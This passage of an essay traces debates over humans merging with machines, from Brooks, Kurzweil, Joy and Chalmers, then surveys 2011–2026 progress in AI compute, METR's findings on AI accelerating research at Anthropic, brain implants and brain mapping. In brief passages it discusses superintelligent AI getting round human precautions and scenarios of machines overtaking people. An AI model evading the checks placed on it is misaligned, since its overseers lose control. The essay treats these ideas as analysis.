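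Brooks assumed that merged people would always be "a step ahead" of pure robots. In a passage from his book that *Fast, Cheap, and Out of Control* reproduces, he argued that people could match any robot because they would be able to redesign their bodies as freely as engineers redesign machines, and that "we will be taking over from ourselves".

This argument is convincing for limbs, since a better robot leg is also a better artificial leg. But a robot's intelligence probably comes from software, and nobody can attach software to a brain the way a prosthetist attaches a leg. The devices Brooks listed only restored lost abilities.

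He did have a reason to think there was time. According to Times Higher Education's *Now monkeys control robots*, he expected a personal computer to surpass the brain's computing power within twenty years, but he did not think this would be enough for a mind. He suspected that living things depend on some undiscovered principle, which he called "the juice". If AI has to wait for that discovery while implants need only engineering, merger has a head start of unknown length, because the discovery might come at any time.

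Kurzweil (2002), in *Review of Flesh and Machines*, agreed with Brooks about the hardware but disagreed about the missing principles. He thought researchers already knew some of them and would find the rest by reverse engineering the brain. Brooks had complained that Kurzweil neglected the hormones and neurotransmitters around the neurons. Kurzweil answered that these carry little information and are easier to model than the neurons. If he was right, Brooks's robots would become intelligent sooner, and merged people would also need to be ready sooner.

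Brooks also answered Joy's fear that humanity would be lost. He held that people are nothing more than an ordered collection of biomolecules, and so are already machines. Steve Talbott objected in a chapter called *Flesh and Machines: The Mere Assertions of Rodney Brooks*. Even if Brooks was right about what people are made of, it doesn't follow that any replacement would be acceptable. A painting is nothing more than paint on canvas, but its owner would still mind if someone repainted it.

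### Kurzweil's schedule

*The Singularity Is Near* (2005) set out merger as a programme with dates. Kurzweil now used two estimates of the brain's computing power. Reproducing what each region of the brain does would take 10^16 calculations a second. Copying a particular person would take 10^19, because the copy has to include the details of about 10^11 neurons and 10^14 connections.

The programme begins with scanning the brain. In 2005 the usual magnetic resonance scanners resolved one to three millimetres, far too coarse to show a neuron. A machine at Texas A&M University could image a whole mouse brain in a month at a resolution of 250 millionths of a millimetre, but only by slicing it up. Kurzweil reported that the resolution of scanners outside the skull, measured by volume, was doubling every year. At that rate, a scanner that resolved one millimetre in 2005 would resolve a thousandth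 of a millimetre in about 2035. Kurzweil wanted the data in the 2020s, so his plan relied on nanobots to scan the brain from inside.

The nanobots would be about the size of a blood cell, and the brain's capillaries have an unusually tight lining that would keep them out of the surrounding tissue. A device small enough to slip through would be too small to do much. Kurzweil suggested several ways round this. For example, a nanobot could stay in the capillary and push an arm through the lining to reach neurons, almost all of which lie within two or three cell-widths of a capillary. The arm would have to reach 50 thousandths of a millimetre and be less than 20 millionths of a millimetre wide, making it at least 2,500 times as long as it is wide. Robert Freitas also proposed that the nanobot could break through the lining and repair the hole behind it.

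Researchers would then model the brain region by region. Kurzweil thought they would not have to record every connection, because the wiring within a region repeats. The resulting software would give them AI, and nanobots would add machine intelligence to living brains.

| When | What Kurzweil expected |
|---|---|
| 2020s | Nanobots scan the brain from inside and begin to augment it |
| About 2025 | Full molecular manufacturing |
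| 2029 | A computer passes for a human in conversation (the Turing test) |
| Early 2030s | $1,000 buys enough computing power to run an upload |
| End of the 2030s | Successful uploading |
| 2045 | The Singularity |

He calculated the last date from the price of computing. At 10^16 calculations a second each, ten billion people would together perform 10^26 a second. In the early 2030s, $1,000 would buy 10^17 calculations a second. The world would spend a trillion dollars a year on computers, so each year's new machines would match the human total. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 would buy 10^26 calculations a second, and a year's production would be a billion times as powerful as all human brains together.

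Going from 10^17 to 10^26 takes thirty doublings. Computing would have to double in value about every five months to fit them between 2032 and 2045. If it doubled once a year, the date would be about 2062. Kurzweil did expect the doubling time to shrink, so his forecast is consistent, but the date is much less certain than the steady curves in his book suggest. The date also applies only to computing power, and the world could produce all those machines without connecting any of them to a brain.

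### Why brain science and AI had to advance together

Kurzweil still counted on brain research to supply both the AI and the means of merging with it, since learning to read neurons' signals goes a long way towards learning to send useful ones back. He expected nanotechnology and strong AI to help each other develop, with nanotechnology arriving only a few years earlier.

Even on this schedule, uploading comes about a decade after human-level AI, because of how Kurzweil thought uploading would work. Extropians had hoped to copy a brain by brute force without understanding it. Kurzweil thought this was possible in theory but unlikely in practice, because researchers would not know which details of a synapse matter. They could be sure only when a simulation based on their theory passed the Turing test. An artificial mind would therefore have to exist before anyone could upload, which is close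 to Yudkowsky's order of events.

Kurzweil's argument required AI to stay manageable during that decade. He accepted that machines able to redesign themselves would eventually far surpass human intelligence, but he did not think this would happen as soon as one passed the Turing test. A hundred people from a shopping mall, he argued, would make little progress at improving human intelligence, even with the brain's design in front of them, and a machine at their level would do no better. It would have to become the equal of a hundred engineers, then a thousand, then a million, which he expected to take until the 2040s.

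This is a sensible warning against treating human-level ability as a point after which everything changes. But a machine's abilities need not develop together as an average person's do, and one that barely passes for human in conversation might already be an excellent programmer. Kurzweil himself wrote that machines would match the best human skills in every field and share whatever they learned. He based the roughly fifteen years between the Turing test and the Singularity on the price of computers, and did not estimate how long machines would take to get from an average person's ability to an engineer's.

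He also admitted that most AI research had used methods unrelated to how the brain works, which he attributed to a lack of good scanning tools. If those methods succeeded before the tools were available, merger would start late.

### The book's answer to Joy

In the book's eighth chapter, Kurzweil repeated much of what he had written in 2000 about fine-grained relinquishment, but now put the dangers and defences in order. Nanobots that destroy viruses would end the danger from engineered diseases in the 2020s. Strong AI would then protect people from hostile nanobots. By his dates, the world would have to survive about four years of full nanotechnology before strong AI arrived.

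He calculated how bad those years could be. Living things contain about 10^45 carbon atoms and a nanobot might need a million, so replacing all life would take 10^39 nanobots, or 130 doublings. At 100 seconds each, that is about three and a half hours. In practice it would take weeks, because such small machines travel slowly. But an attacker could first spread them thinly around the world, until they contained one in every thousand trillion of those carbon atoms, then have them all multiply at once. Fifty doublings would replace the rest in about ninety minutes. No government could organise a response in that time, so the defence would have to be in place already.

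Kurzweil therefore wanted a worldwide immune system of protective nanobots, which he thought would eventually have to replicate too. He made an exception for it to the Foresight Institute's rule against replicators that can survive in nature. In an imaginary conversation in the book, Charles Darwin points out that an immune system spread through the biosphere looks like the first stage of the attack, and that somebody might hack it. Kurzweil's character replies that "we'll have to be careful about that, won't we?" Joy had made the same objection to shields. Kurzweil's serious answer, which assumed that the attackers would exist anyway, was that a person with no immune system would die within weeks, so the risk of an autoimmune disease is worth taking.

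Nothing in the sequence protects people from strong AI. Kurzweil thought no purely technical strategy could, because a greater intelligence will always find a way round a lesser one's precautions. Here he used merger as a reply to Joy, which he had not done in 2000. He wrote that AI would be embedded in our bodies and brains, and would reflect our values "because it will be us". He recommended relying on a free market, in which the public accepts or rejects each small step, and promoting liberty and tolerance in the meantime. He admitted that this was vague.

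Kurzweil's argument is vague and depends on timing. An AI embedded in people might well share their values, but on his schedule the first human-level AI runs on computers outside the brain. The free market is also a doubtful safeguard, since Moravec had expected a completely free one to price biological humans out of existence. And people in 2005 already disagreed violently about values.

The chapter also changed Joy's position, or at least how it was understood. Joy told Kurzweil by e-mail that he had never intended broad relinquishment. He wanted to limit the technologies that were too dangerous, for example by prohibiting self-replicating nanotechnology and not publishing the gene sequences of pathogens. He hoped scientists would adopt light rules voluntarily, because rules made after a catastrophe would be harsher. By then he was a venture capitalist, and his investments included nanotechnology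 for renewable energy. His 2000 essay had proposed limiting the pursuit of knowledge in terms broad enough to justify More's and Kurzweil's reading, but his clarified position is hard to distinguish from fine-grained relinquishment.

### The 1918 influenza genome

A real case soon tested this agreement. In October 2005 two teams of scientists announced that they had reconstructed the 1918 influenza virus, which killed about 50 million people, and the US health department put its full genome in GenBank, a public database. On 9 October, in KurzweilAI's *Ray Kurzweil calls for 1918 flu genome to be ‘un-published’* (2005), Kurzweil called the decision to publish the genome extremely dangerous and asked for the data to be removed. Eight days later he and Joy made the case together in The New York Times.

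In an extract from *A recipe for destruction* posted to the Politech mailing list, Kurzweil and Joy (2005) suggested that scientists could publish particular findings, such as a mutation that helped make the virus so virulent, without the complete recipe. Researchers who gave suitable security assurances might still get the whole genome. Kurzweil and Joy wanted scientific organisations to agree internationally on such limits. The Foresight Institute quoted their call for "a new Manhattan Project" to develop defences against new viruses, natural or man-made.

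Each man had moved towards the other's position. Joy, who had written in 2000 that the new technologies were too powerful to shield against in time, was now asking for an enormous programme to develop shields. Kurzweil was asking scientists to withhold knowledge, as he had done himself in the mid-1980s, when he left engineered diseases out of his first book so as not to give anybody ideas.

Kurzweil's own evidence shows how restricting knowledge could hinder defence. He argued in *The Singularity Is Near* that defenders had contained software viruses because the necessary knowledge was widely available. He was also encouraged by the response to SARS, a deadly new virus that spread in 2003. Researchers sequenced it within 31 days, which quickly led to a test for carriers. A rule that slowed the sharing of sequences might also have delayed the test. The case for secrecy is stronger for a virus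 that no longer circulates, such as the 1918 influenza virus, but a related strain could always appear.

The agreement shows that little of the dispute over relinquishment was about pathogens. The article does not discuss merger, which offers no protection from a virus.

### McKibben and the meaning of effort

Bill McKibben, who had shared a panel with Joy and Kurzweil in 2001, thought both men were missing what people would lose even if everything went well. In *Enough* (2003) he wrote mostly about parents who would engineer their children's genes. He argued that running a marathon matters to the runner because she finds out what she can do. If her parents had bought her endurance, she could never be sure how much of the achievement was her own. Competition would also force other parents to buy enhancements, and each enhanced child would soon be outdated, like last year's software, next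 to a younger sibling with newer ones.

McKibben's case is strongest for children, who have no say in their own design, whereas adults can choose whether to get an implant. But Brooks's story about the entrance tests suggests that this choice may not stay voluntary for long, in which case McKibben's point about competition applies to adults too.

McKibben compared technology to beer, saying that one is good and eight are a mistake. Kurzweil mocked the comparison because it ignored the people whom further progress could cure. This is a fair reply to anyone who wants to stop medicine, but it doesn't justify enhancing healthy people. He came closer to the real disagreement in an imaginary conversation with an environmentalist called Bill, who says that our limitations are part of being human. Kurzweil answers that the essence of being human is reaching beyond them. He also asked where anyone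 would draw the line, and whether, if a person with one neural implant is human, a person with 500 million or 650 million nanobots is too.

There can be a real difference without an exact number to mark it, just as some men are bald although nobody can say how many hairs a man must lose to become so. McKibben doesn't need to draw a line anyway, because he needs to claim only that some achievements become worth less when a machine supplies the ability. Many people who have climbed a mountain that also has a cable car would agree. Whether new achievements would replace the old ones is a question about values, and neither man had much evidence on it.

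McKibben offered historical cases, which earlier arguments for restraint had lacked. The Amish decide as a community which technologies to adopt, and Japan largely gave up firearms for more than two centuries after 1600. But the Japanese case also gives a reason to doubt restraint, since it worked while the country was isolated and ended after foreign warships arrived.

### De Garis and the people who refuse

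Some people would presumably take McKibben's advice and refuse to merge. Hugo de Garis, an AI researcher who tried to build artificial brains, expected this to end in war. In *The Artilect War* (2005) he predicted that humanity would divide over whether to build "artilects", machines vastly more intelligent than people. "Cosmists" would want to build them, and "Terrans" would want to stop the Cosmists, by killing them if necessary. A third group would hope to become artilects themselves by adding machinery to their brains. De Garis thought the war would come late in the century and could kill billions.

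More had presented merger as the way to avoid a conflict between humans and machines. De Garis saw no reason for Terrans to find a merged person less frightening than a machine, since nearly all of that person's intelligence would be artificial. Kurzweil's figures support de Garis's point. Kurzweil's book describes Drexler's design for a mechanical computer that would perform 10^21 calculations a second in a cubic centimetre. At that density, a grain of one cubic millimetre, invisible from outside the person, would perform 10^18 calculations a second, as many as a hundred brains by Kurzweil's lower estimate.

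The Terrans would also have a motive to attack before the artilects are ready, because their chances get worse every year that the others improve. This is the most plausible part of the argument. The estimated death toll is much less convincing. De Garis got it by extrapolating the growth in deaths from major wars since Napoleon, but when he published, there had been no war on the scale of the Second World War for sixty years.

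Kurzweil's scenario contains two replies. The first is that most people will want the technology and get it quickly. He estimated that the delay between early and late adopters was about a decade in 2005 and would shrink to a couple of years by the mid-2020s. If computing power doubled every five months, as the 2045 date requires, a late adopter two years behind would still have only about a twenty-fifth of the early adopter's computing power. A shorter delay also wouldn't help people who don't want the technology.

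Kurzweil's second reply was that people who merged would look after everybody else. The whole biosphere contains less than a millionth of the solar system's matter and energy, so preserving it would take almost none of their resources, and he expected them to revere their biological heritage. In the book, Kurzweil's character compares this to preserving the rain forest. Molly, an invented woman of 2004, replies sarcastically that we are doing a wonderful job with the rain forest. Kurzweil deserves credit for including the objection, but he had no good answer to it. People who refused to merge would depend on the goodwill of those who had merged, whom de Garis's Terrans would not trust.

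### Whether a copy is the same person

In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil was not sure that copying the pattern is always enough to preserve a person. He imagined being scanned in his sleep and told in the morning that a perfect copy had been built and his old body was no longer needed. He would object. The copy might share his memories and fool his friends, but he would still be there, so the copy must be someone else. He concluded that if the scanners destroyed the original, that would be the end of him.

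Suppose surgeons replace a small part of a man's brain with an electronic equivalent, as they had already done for patients with Parkinson's disease. He is obviously still there. They then replace the rest, part by part, until no biological brain is left. He did not die at any point, yet the result is exactly the same as if they had copied him and destroyed the original. Neurons also replace all their molecules within about a month in ordinary life, which adds a further puzzle.

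Kurzweil left the paradox unsolved and said he remained a patternist. In practice he preferred a gradual transfer, in which nanobots would take over more and more of a person's thinking until the biological part hardly mattered, and nobody would notice the change. This will not reassure people who doubt that uploads are conscious. If consciousness needs living neurons, it might fade during the process while the person went on saying that everything was fine, and Kurzweil agreed that no objective test could detect the loss.

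### Chalmers on integration

The philosopher David Chalmers took up both problems in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010). He argued that machines far more intelligent than humans would probably appear within centuries unless something prevented it, and listed four options for humans once they did: extinction, isolation, inferiority and integration. Extinction is undesirable, and isolation would cut humans off from whatever the machines were achieving. Inferiority might be unworkable because the machines would run so much faster than humans, and it would threaten to make human lives less significant. This leaves integration, in which people become superintelligent themselves.

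Chalmers thought that people who wanted to match the machines' speed would probably have to give up their biological core entirely in the long run. That would make implants at best a stage on the way to uploading, as the slowness of neurons already suggested. He discussed integration only after discussing how to make the first superhuman AI safe. He treated merger as a way people might live well after surviving a Singularity, whereas More had wanted it to help them survive one.

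Chalmers preferred gradual uploading for reasons similar to Kurzweil's, but he argued for it more carefully. To test whether consciousness would survive, he first imagined tiny devices replacing a brain's neurons one at a time, each doing exactly what its neuron did. If consciousness disappeared, it would do so either suddenly or gradually. A sudden loss would mean that replacing a single neuron had ended it. A gradual loss would mean that someone whose experience had half faded still sincerely reported vivid colours and pains, and was completely wrong about his own mind although nothing in his thinking had malfunctioned. Chalmers found both possibilities hard to believe, so he concluded that consciousness would most likely remain.

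For identity, he imagined replacing 1 per cent of a man called Dave's brain every month for 100 months:

1. After each replacement, Dave is the same person he was the month before.
2. If that is true of every replacement, the fully uploaded Dave is the original Dave.
3. Therefore the fully uploaded Dave is the original Dave.

The second premise follows from the logic of identity, because if A is B and B is C, then A is C. Someone who denies the first premise has to say which replacement killed Dave. If 1 per cent seems like a lot, the surgeons can replace one neuron at a time. It is very hard to believe that losing a single neuron kills anyone, since people lose neurons all the time.

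Chalmers weighed this against the argument that troubled Kurzweil. If scanning leaves the original person alive, the upload seems to be someone else, and destroying the original can hardly change that. Chalmers did not think either argument was decisive. He was reasonably confident that a person would survive gradual uploading, and said he would be happy to undergo it if the alternative was an increasingly slow biological life.

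Joy had asked whether people who were "downloaded" would still be themselves, and whether they would even be human. Chalmers argued for an answer to the first question, where Joy had only asserted one. The weak point in his argument is its reliance on a chain of small steps, because such reasoning can also support false conclusions. The philosopher Derek Parfit had imagined surgeons replacing his cells a few at a time until the result was an exact copy of Greta Garbo. No single step seems to end his life, but the person at the end is surely not Parfit. Chalmers can reply that his case is different, because each new part does exactly what the old one did and Dave's memories and character never change.

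That reply defends uploading but leaves out the purpose of merging, which is to keep up with the machines. An upload that thinks exactly as Dave did is no match for a superintelligence, even if it runs faster. Dave would have to improve himself, and the new parts would no longer do what the old ones did. A modest improvement is probably harmless, since growing up also changes people a great deal and most of us believe we survived it. But Kurzweil expected intelligence to multiply a billionfold, and a mind altered that much may have no more in common with Dave than Garbo has with Parfit.

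The gradual method is also slow. Dave's operation takes 100 months, or more than eight years, in which computers that double in power every year would become over 300 times as powerful. Chalmers considered speeding it up until it took seconds or less. If Dave survives at every speed, he should also survive an instantaneous replacement, which is very like the scan and destruction that Kurzweil thought would kill him. If he does not, his survival depends on the pace, and people who want to catch up with the machines have a reason to accept the delay.

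## Progress in machines and in brain interfaces, 2011–2026

By December 2026 nobody had uploaded a human mind, gradually or all at once. Computers had improved about as fast as Joy expected, and AI had arrived roughly when Kurzweil expected or sooner. Brain-computer interfaces had improved too, but they were still used mainly to restore some speech and control to paralysed people. AI developers had also learned very little about brains from building their systems, which removed Kurzweil's main reason for expecting merger to keep pace with AI.

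### Joy's million-fold computer

Joy expected computers in 2030 to be a million times as powerful as the PCs of 2000. A fast PC in 2000 performed roughly a billion operations a second. In January 2025 Nvidia began selling the RTX 5090, a $1,999 graphics card that performs about 105 trillion operations a second. That is a gain of about 100,000 times in 25 years, or one doubling every 18 months, the rate Joy had assumed. Five more years at that rate would bring the gain to about a million times.

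Joy was wrong about where the gain would come from. Molecular electronics never replaced silicon. Chip designers instead put many small processors side by side, more than 20,000 of them on this card. A desktop processor still runs at only about six billion cycles a second, perhaps six times the rate of 2000, so a program whose steps must run in order has sped up by far less than 100,000-fold. Neural networks get nearly the full benefit because most of their work is multiplication that thousands of processors can do at once.

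The card just reaches Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power, in the decade he predicted. Kurzweil's estimate is nearly 200 times what the card can do, so the cheap computer as powerful as a brain that he predicted is late. However, AI programs can use less precise arithmetic, which the card does many times faster.

Leading AI models are trained on many chips at once. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in the field, estimates that the computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after growing roughly sixfold in 2023. It also found that the capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Capacity is growing faster than chips improve because companies are spending more. Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third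 quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023. Society has now invested billions of dollars in AI, although Raj Reddy said in 2000 that it would not invest that much in robots that exceed human abilities.

Software was expected to improve more slowly than hardware, and even Kurzweil thought programmers would become only ten times as productive in twenty years. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill, and found that it fell 13-fold every year. In January 2025, a version of OpenAI's o3 scored 75 per cent on a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science, at about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question.

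Cheaper chips can explain only a small part of this. By their comparison, the cost of computing fell about a sixth as fast, or roughly 1.5-fold a year. Most of the rest presumably came from better models and better ways of running them. The 13-fold figure is an average. The cost falls at a rate of 75-fold a year just after a model first reaches a score, perhaps because companies can briefly charge a premium, and at 4.7-fold a year two years later. The 13-fold figure also leaves out the cost of having somebody check the answer.

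### Trained on data instead of copied from a brain

In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained a neural network to name the objects in photographs, using 1.2 million labelled examples and two graphics cards made for video games. In a contest that year, the network's five best guesses missed the right answer about 15 per cent of the time, compared with 26 per cent for the next best entry. The result persuaded much of the field to switch to neural networks.

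A network of this kind is a long chain of simple arithmetic containing millions of adjustable numbers. During training, a program gives it an example, measures how wrong its answer is, calculates how much each number contributed to the error, and changes every number slightly to reduce the error. After enough repetitions, the network does well on examples it has never seen. Language models are trained the same way on text, with the next word as the right answer. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, had 175 billion adjustable numbers. Developers later added reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and the training strengthens whatever led to a good result.

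Neurons inspired the earliest of these networks, but nobody has shown that the brain learns by this procedure. GPT-3's developers did not need a model of the auditory cortex or a nanobot scan to build it. Holland had told the Stanford audience that AI would not get far without a better theory of intelligence. AI got a long way with a good training method, a lot of data and enormous computers, though there is still no accepted theory of intelligence.

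Kurzweil's timeline depended on brain research supplying both AI and the means of merging with it. But researchers learn nothing about what a neuron's signals mean, or how to place an electrode beside it, by training a larger network. AI could therefore advance as long as there were chips and data, while work on brain interfaces had to wait for surgeons, volunteers and neuroscientists.

In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had people chat for five minutes with a human and a machine at the same time and then pick the human. Participants picked GPT-4.5, instructed to play a particular sort of person, 73 per cent of the time. Kurzweil had forecast that a computer would pass for human in 2029. The test he agreed to in a 2002 bet with the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor is much harder, with interviews lasting hours, but a five-minute pass four years early still supports his forecast.

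The nonprofit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) measures AI by the length of the tasks it can finish, based on how long those tasks take people. In November 2026 it published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's original plot showed this length doubling every four months, and some abilities continue to improve exponentially. The models did worse on tasks where success is a matter of judgement. For example, METR asked them to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful.

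Epoch AI got a similar result that month when it tested six models, including the two that lead its general index of AI ability, on real office tasks from its own staff. None met the standard it sets for employees. Kurzweil had argued that a machine would have to progress slowly from an average person's level to an engineer's. These systems instead became excellent at programming and mathematics before they could reliably do routine work for a research group.

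### AI at work on AI

Kurzweil and Yudkowsky both expected AI to speed up its own development but disagreed about how abruptly. Between August and October 2026, METR examined whether this was happening at Anthropic by reviewing internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR accepts no payment for such work, though AI companies give it access to their models.

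METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that the measured acceleration was 1.9-fold, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and that METR tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI. METR ruled out faster growth in training computation as the explanation.

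These figures are very uncertain. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that other analyses of the benchmarks give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from other laboratories lowers the estimate to 1.4. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the basis for the 80 per cent.

A doubling of progress implies a much larger boost to the researchers, as Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues. (She works at METR but took no part in the assessment.) AI improves because developers use more computing to train it and because they find better algorithms. Let c be the growth rate that comes from computing and a the growth rate that comes from algorithms. If overall progress doubles while c stays the same, the new rate for algorithms has to be

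2(a + c) − c = 2a + c,

which is 2 + c/a times the old one. If computing had been contributing half as much as algorithms, algorithms must now improve 2.5 times as fast. If the contributions had been equal, they must improve three times as fast. Cotra widens this to a range of two to three, to allow for doubt about AI's share of the acceleration.

Finding better algorithms in turn takes both researchers' labour and computing for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally and that progress rises with the square root of each. Without more experiments, labour would then have to become nine times as productive to triple progress, and four times as productive to double it. She also allows for the easier ideas being found first, and arrives at a factor of about ten. Informal estimates by Anthropic's staff ran as high as 12, but METR gave them little weight because the respondents had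 not thought about them for long.

The square root is the weakest part of the calculation. Suppose algorithms are improving 2.5 times as fast. If labour matters more than experiments, with an exponent of 0.7 instead of 0.5, the researchers need to be only 3.7 times as productive. With an exponent of 0.3, they need to be 21 times as productive.

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI", which it defines as a doubling that AI plausibly caused. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR thought it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed the associated early warning level. Early in November, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and Cotra concluded from METR's findings that it already had. Either way, the feedback that Kurzweil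 put in his equations for hardware now seems to operate in software, though it speeds up AI much more than brain surgery.

### What implants can do

About a million people have received cochlear implants, and well over 100,000 have electrodes deep in the brain that ease the tremors of Parkinson's disease. These devices send signals into the nervous system but don't let the user control a computer. Implants that read a person's intentions are far rarer. A review by Patrick-Krueger and colleagues found fewer than 70 people who had received one in a trial by 2023.

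Neuralink, the company Elon Musk founded in 2016, implanted its first device in a person in January 2024, according to AiSeek's *Neuralink gains FDA approval for first pivotal brain‑computer implant trial* (2026). By late November 2026 it had worked with more than 30 people. That month the US Food and Drug Administration allowed it to begin a pivotal trial, which gathers the evidence a company needs to sell a device, Silverman reports in *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*. The participants will have ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement. Probably no more than a few hundred people worldwide have ever controlled a computer through an implant.

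They use it to do things that most people do with their hands and voices. *The Merge*, by Vance, describes how Neuralink's first recipient, Noland Arbaugh, moves a cursor by thinking. In May 2024 the company reported that he had reached 8 bits a second in a test that involves clicking on squares in a grid. With about a thousand squares, each correct choice carries about ten bits, so he was making somewhat less than one correct choice a second. The company's engineers managed about ten bits a second with a mouse. In the weeks after his operation, some of the electrode threads had pulled out of his brain, and Neuralink had to rewrite its software to make up for the lost signals.

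Decoding attempted speech is faster. In 2023 Francis Willett and colleagues at Stanford placed electrodes in the speech areas of the brain of a woman who could no longer speak intelligibly because of ALS. As she tried to speak, a neural network turned her neural activity into probabilities for each speech sound, and a language model chose the most likely words. She reached 62 words a minute, with about one word in four wrong. Sean Metzger and colleagues reached 78 words a minute that year with a stroke survivor, with a similar error rate. In 2024 Nicholas Card and colleagues decoded about 97 per cent of words correctly for a man with ALS, who used the system to talk with family and friends at about 32 words a minute.

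Moran (2026), in *Brain implants are beginning to move from science fiction into clinical trials*, writes that such speeds approach natural conversation, though the fastest of these results is only about half the 160 words a minute at which people talk. Still, in 2017 the record for typing through an implant, held by Chethan Pandarinath and colleagues, was 39 characters a minute, or about eight words. A tenfold gain in six years is a doubling every 22 months, close to the pace of Moore's law.

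This growth in speed cannot continue for long in the same way, because one more doubling from 78 words a minute would bring a patient up to normal speech. All the results above restore an ability the patient had lost. A healthy person gains nothing from an implant until it does better than a voice and a keyboard, and none of these implants does.

A 2018 experiment by Robert Hampson and colleagues perhaps came closest to enhancement. They worked with epilepsy patients whose doctors had already placed electrodes in the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory, to locate their seizures. The researchers recorded the pattern of activity when a patient remembered something correctly, then stimulated the hippocampus with a similar pattern during later tests. Short-term memory improved by about 35 per cent. But epilepsy often damages memory, so this too may have been mostly repair, and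 better recall of pictures would not help anyone keep up with an AI.

Sending information into the brain has also helped with movement. In 2021 Sharlene Flesher and colleagues stimulated the touch area of a paralysed man's brain whenever the robot hand he controlled touched something. This halved the time he needed to pick up and move objects.

Musk has argued that people fall behind computers largely because they output information so slowly. Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister of Caltech questioned this in a 2024 paper. They estimated that people act, speak and solve problems at about ten bits a second, whatever the task, although their senses take in about a billion. If the delay is in the thinking, a faster way to output information would remove very little of it, and Arbaugh's 8 bits a second was already close to the limit. A supporter of merger can answer that an implant might reach the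 much larger flow of information inside the brain before it narrows to a single decision. That would require learning what those internal signals mean, which AI developers did not have to do.

Merging with machines would also require many more electrodes. Neuralink's device has 1,024, whereas the implant that BrainGate, a research consortium, tested in 2004 had about 100. Each thread of electrodes pushed into the cortex displaces some tissue, which limits how many threads a brain can take. Neuralink received a patent in November 2026 for a different approach, in which neurons grown outside the body lie on the surface of the cortex and grow into it. A camera or electrodes would read them and light would send signals back, according to Inside BCI's *Neuralink is granted a US patent on a brain interface* (2026). This is an attractive way to avoid the damage, but a patent is not evidence that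 it would work in a person.

### Maps of the brain

Kurzweil's programme required detailed scans of living human brains in the 2020s. The nanobots meant to scan the brain from inside do not exist, and scanners outside the skull have fallen far short of the annual doubling in resolution by volume that he reported in 2005. In 2024 French researchers published images from the most powerful MRI scanner yet used on people, which resolves 0.2 millimetres in two directions and one millimetre in the third. Compared with the one-millimetre cubes of 2005, that is a 25-fold improvement in 19 years, or a doubling about every four years, whereas annual doubling would have produced a improvement of half a million times.

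Researchers have done much better with dead tissue, which they can slice. In October 2024 Sven Dorkenwald and colleagues published the complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, with about 139,000 neurons and 50 million connections. Software traced the neurons through the images, but people spent about 33 person-years correcting its mistakes.

Philip Shiu and colleagues soon built a simple simulation from little more than the fly's wiring diagram and a prediction of which neurons excite others and which inhibit them. When they activated the simulated neurons that taste sugar, the simulation correctly predicted which neurons would make the fly feed. This gives some support to the extropians' hope of copying a brain by brute force, which Kurzweil had doubted. But a feeding reflex is much simpler than a mind, and the model neurons cannot learn. Biologists finished mapping the wiring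 of a worm with 302 neurons in 1986, and forty years later no simulation reproduces everything the worm does.

In April 2025 a consortium called MICrONS published a map of a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, with about 200,000 cells and 523 million connections. Before cutting the tissue into nearly 28,000 slices, the researchers recorded about 75,000 of its neurons while the mouse watched videos, so they could compare the neurons' activity with their connections. The sample produced 1.6 petabytes of data. A human brain has a volume of about 1.2 million cubic millimetres, so mapping all of it at that level of detail would produce nearly two million petabytes.

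The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, by Niccolò Zanichelli and colleagues, reviews progress in recording neurons, mapping their connections and simulating them. It estimates that mapping cost roughly $16,500 per neuron for the worm and had fallen to about $100 in recent work on young zebrafish, halving about every five years. At $100 per neuron, mapping the connections alone would cost $7 billion for a mouse brain's 70 million neurons and $8.6 trillion for a human brain's 86 billion.

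From the worm in 1986 to the fly in 2024, the number of neurons in a complete wiring diagram doubled about every 4.3 years. A human brain is another 19 doublings away, which at the same pace would take until about 2107. Kurzweil's timeline required it by the end of the 2020s. Two animals are a poor basis for a forecast, though, and a well-funded project with better software might go much faster.

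### Growth rates compared

Stevenson and Kording found in 2011 that the number of neurons scientists could record at once had doubled about every seven years since the 1950s. The increase from BrainGate's 100 electrodes to Neuralink's 1,024 twenty years later fits that rate reasonably well. At that rate, an implant with a million electrodes would take another seventy years.

| What improved | Time to double | Measured by |
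|---|---|---|
| AI performance per dollar | About 3 months | Roodman and Bye |
| Length of tasks AI can finish | 4 months | METR, in Newsroom America |
| New AI computing capacity per quarter | 9 months | Epoch AI |
| Words per minute through an implant, 2017–2023 | 22 months | Pandarinath and Metzger, with colleagues |
| MRI resolution by volume, 2005–2024 | About 4 years | The best scanners for living people |
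| Neurons in a complete wiring diagram, 1986–2024 | 4.3 years | The worm and the fly |
| Neurons recorded at once | About 7 years | Stevenson and Kording |

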